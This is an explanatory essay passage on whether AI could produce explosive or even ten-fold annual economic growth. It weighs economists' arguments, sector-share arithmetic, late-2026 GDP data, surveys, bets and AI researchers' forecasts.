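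A rough calculation shows how strong the argument specific to AI must be. If there have been 20 comparable technologies and none caused explosive growth, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 22 chance of doing so. To raise that to even odds, the evidence about AI has to be 21 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't.

Clancy puts the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent if AI can do most human work, and Besiroglu puts it at 65 percent. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the rate of the past century, sustained for a decade. If both had started from a 1 in 22 chance, Clancy would be treating the evidence as about four times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not, and Besiroglu as 39 times as likely. That is a ten-fold difference in how strong they take the evidence to be, though they have largely the same evidence.

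Most of that evidence consists of economic models, and Clancy distrusts them when conditions are so different from those they were built to explain. Economists choose simplifications that do little harm when growth is near 2 percent, but nobody has checked whether that is still true at 20 percent. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them assume that AI and machines together can do whatever people do. Still, Clancy's own estimate is well above 1 in 22, so he too thinks AI is a special case.

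Besiroglu also disputes the choice of comparison. If the relevant cases are past accelerations of growth, such as those that followed farming and industry, another acceleration would be less unusual. Davidson similarly notes that growth has already risen ten-fold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another ten-fold rise, to 30 percent, has some precedent.

Jones objects that such ratios mean little when the starting rate is close to zero. If growth had once been 0.03 percent, the rise to 3 percent would have been 100-fold, and the same argument would support a forecast of 300 percent. History does clearly show that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have used this objection to rule out growth of 3 percent, and would have been wrong. He is right about 1600, but he chose that date with hindsight. An economist in 1913 could look back on a ten-fold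 rise, from about 0.2 percent a year before 1700 to 2.1 percent, and would have been wrong to expect another over the next century. Past ratios are a good reason not to rule out growth of 30 percent, but they are poor evidence that it will happen.

Jones also points out that 30 percent growth for 25 years would make people about 700 times richer, while the average American today is only about 100 times richer than someone on the edge of starvation. He finds a limited burst, perhaps a decade long, more plausible. Davidson agrees that long periods of such growth are less likely, but thinks a burst could come without many new inventions. If everyone could consume as much as people who now spend a million dollars a year, average output per person would be 100 times higher, which would take 18 years of 30 percent growth. Jones answers that many countries are poor because of corruption, conflict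 and weak property rights, and that he has seen no explanation of how AI would fix those problems.

By the same measure, the rise from starvation to today's incomes amounts to two ten-fold increases, so a single ten-fold year in the United States would equal half of it. None of these writers gives a probability for such a year. Their evidence concerns growth of 20 or 30 percent a year, so even a reader convinced by all of it has no particular reason to expect 900 percent.

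### Ten-fold growth in a single company

Parts of an economy sometimes grow ten-fold in a year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelve-fold, from 1.4 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2025 to 17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But the US economy produces roughly 8 trillion dollars of output a quarter, so even if all of Anthropic's new revenue counted as US output, it would have added about 0.2 percent. The true figure is smaller, because much of the revenue pays for computing that other companies supply, and some of it comes from customers who would otherwise have bought something else.

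If a sector makes up a share *s* of the economy and output elsewhere stays constant, its output must grow to 1 + 9/*s* times its starting level for total output to rise ten-fold.

| Share of output | Growth needed in the sector |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4,501-fold |
| 1% | 901-fold |
| 10% | 91-fold |
| 50% | 19-fold |

If a sector that makes up 1 percent of output grows twelve-fold in a year and the rest of the economy stays the same, total output rises by 11 percent. That would be remarkable for a rich country, but it is far below the 900 percent rise that ten-fold growth requires.

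Falling prices reduce the effect further. Suppose a sector with 1 percent of output produces ten times as much at a tenth of the price. Total output rises by 9 percent at the old prices and by 0.9 percent at the new ones. The US accounts average the two methods, which gives about 5 percent. The sector's sales have not changed, so it is still 1 percent of the economy and would have to do this again next year to add as much to growth. Clancy expects this to happen in any industry that AI transforms, unless people want vastly more of what the industry makes.

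### Growth and expectations in late 2026

The US economy was growing quickly in late 2026, though at an ordinary pace by historical standards. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimates that it grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, after 2.2 percent in the second. An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so output rose about 1.1 percent in the third quarter. To grow ten-fold in a year, output would have to rise 78 percent each quarter.

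AI accounts for part of this growth, but mostly through companies' spending on it. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) links the upward revision from the government's first estimate of 3.4 percent to investment in AI infrastructure and software, along with consumer spending. Building a data centre adds to output just as building a hotel does, but it doesn't show that AI has made the rest of the economy more productive.

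Economists mostly expect ordinary growth to continue. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November see little risk of a recession soon, and most often expect the next one to start in 2029 or later. They name a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause. In October the Financial Times published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 54 percent of them expect AI to bring significant gains in growth and productivity to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years. A "significant" gain could be half a percentage point a year, since world productivity has recently grown by only about 0.8 percent a year.

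The public's expectations are similar. Korinek and colleagues surveyed US adults, and the median answers fit a scenario in which output rises by 8 percent by 2030. This is presumably on top of normal growth, since 8 percent over four years would be an ordinary 2 percent a year. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about 80 percent of each group it surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much as it did in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks US output could reach 44 trillion dollars by then under conditions resembling a technological "singularity". That would be growth of roughly 8 percent a year from about 32 trillion now, possibly including inflation.

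Surveys like these give little information about very unlikely events. In an older survey that Davidson cites, every expert was at least 90 percent confident that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. One ten-fold year, with 2 percent growth in all the others, would give an average just under 5 percent over 80 years, so an expert could expect such a year and still give that forecast. Hardly any of them can have had such a year in mind, but the survey had no question about it.

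Bets give a somewhat clearer picture. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether US output per person will rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, or a 20 percent chance. The United States last grew that fast in the early 1940s, while mobilising for war. The article also reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

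Some AI researchers expect much faster change, at least in AI itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion Patel hosted on November 27, Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed the chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent and Erdil at 10 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo's view depends on AI systems making enormous progress with a fixed supply of chips and data, which Erdil doubts they can do.

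Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Besiroglu opened under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", so Erdil's forecast has probably moved at least ten years earlier. His date matters more for growth than the date of an intelligence explosion, because the models produce their highest growth rates when AI can do nearly all work, including physical work. An AI system that is highly intelligent but can't yet build a power station would leave most of the bottlenecks in place.

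Growth would also have to pass through lower rates before reaching 900 percent, unless the change were almost instantaneous. If the US growth rate were 4.3 percent in 2026 and doubled every year, it would reach 17 percent in 2028 and 69 percent in 2030. The wager on 15 percent would pay out in 2028, six years before the first ten-fold year in 2034.
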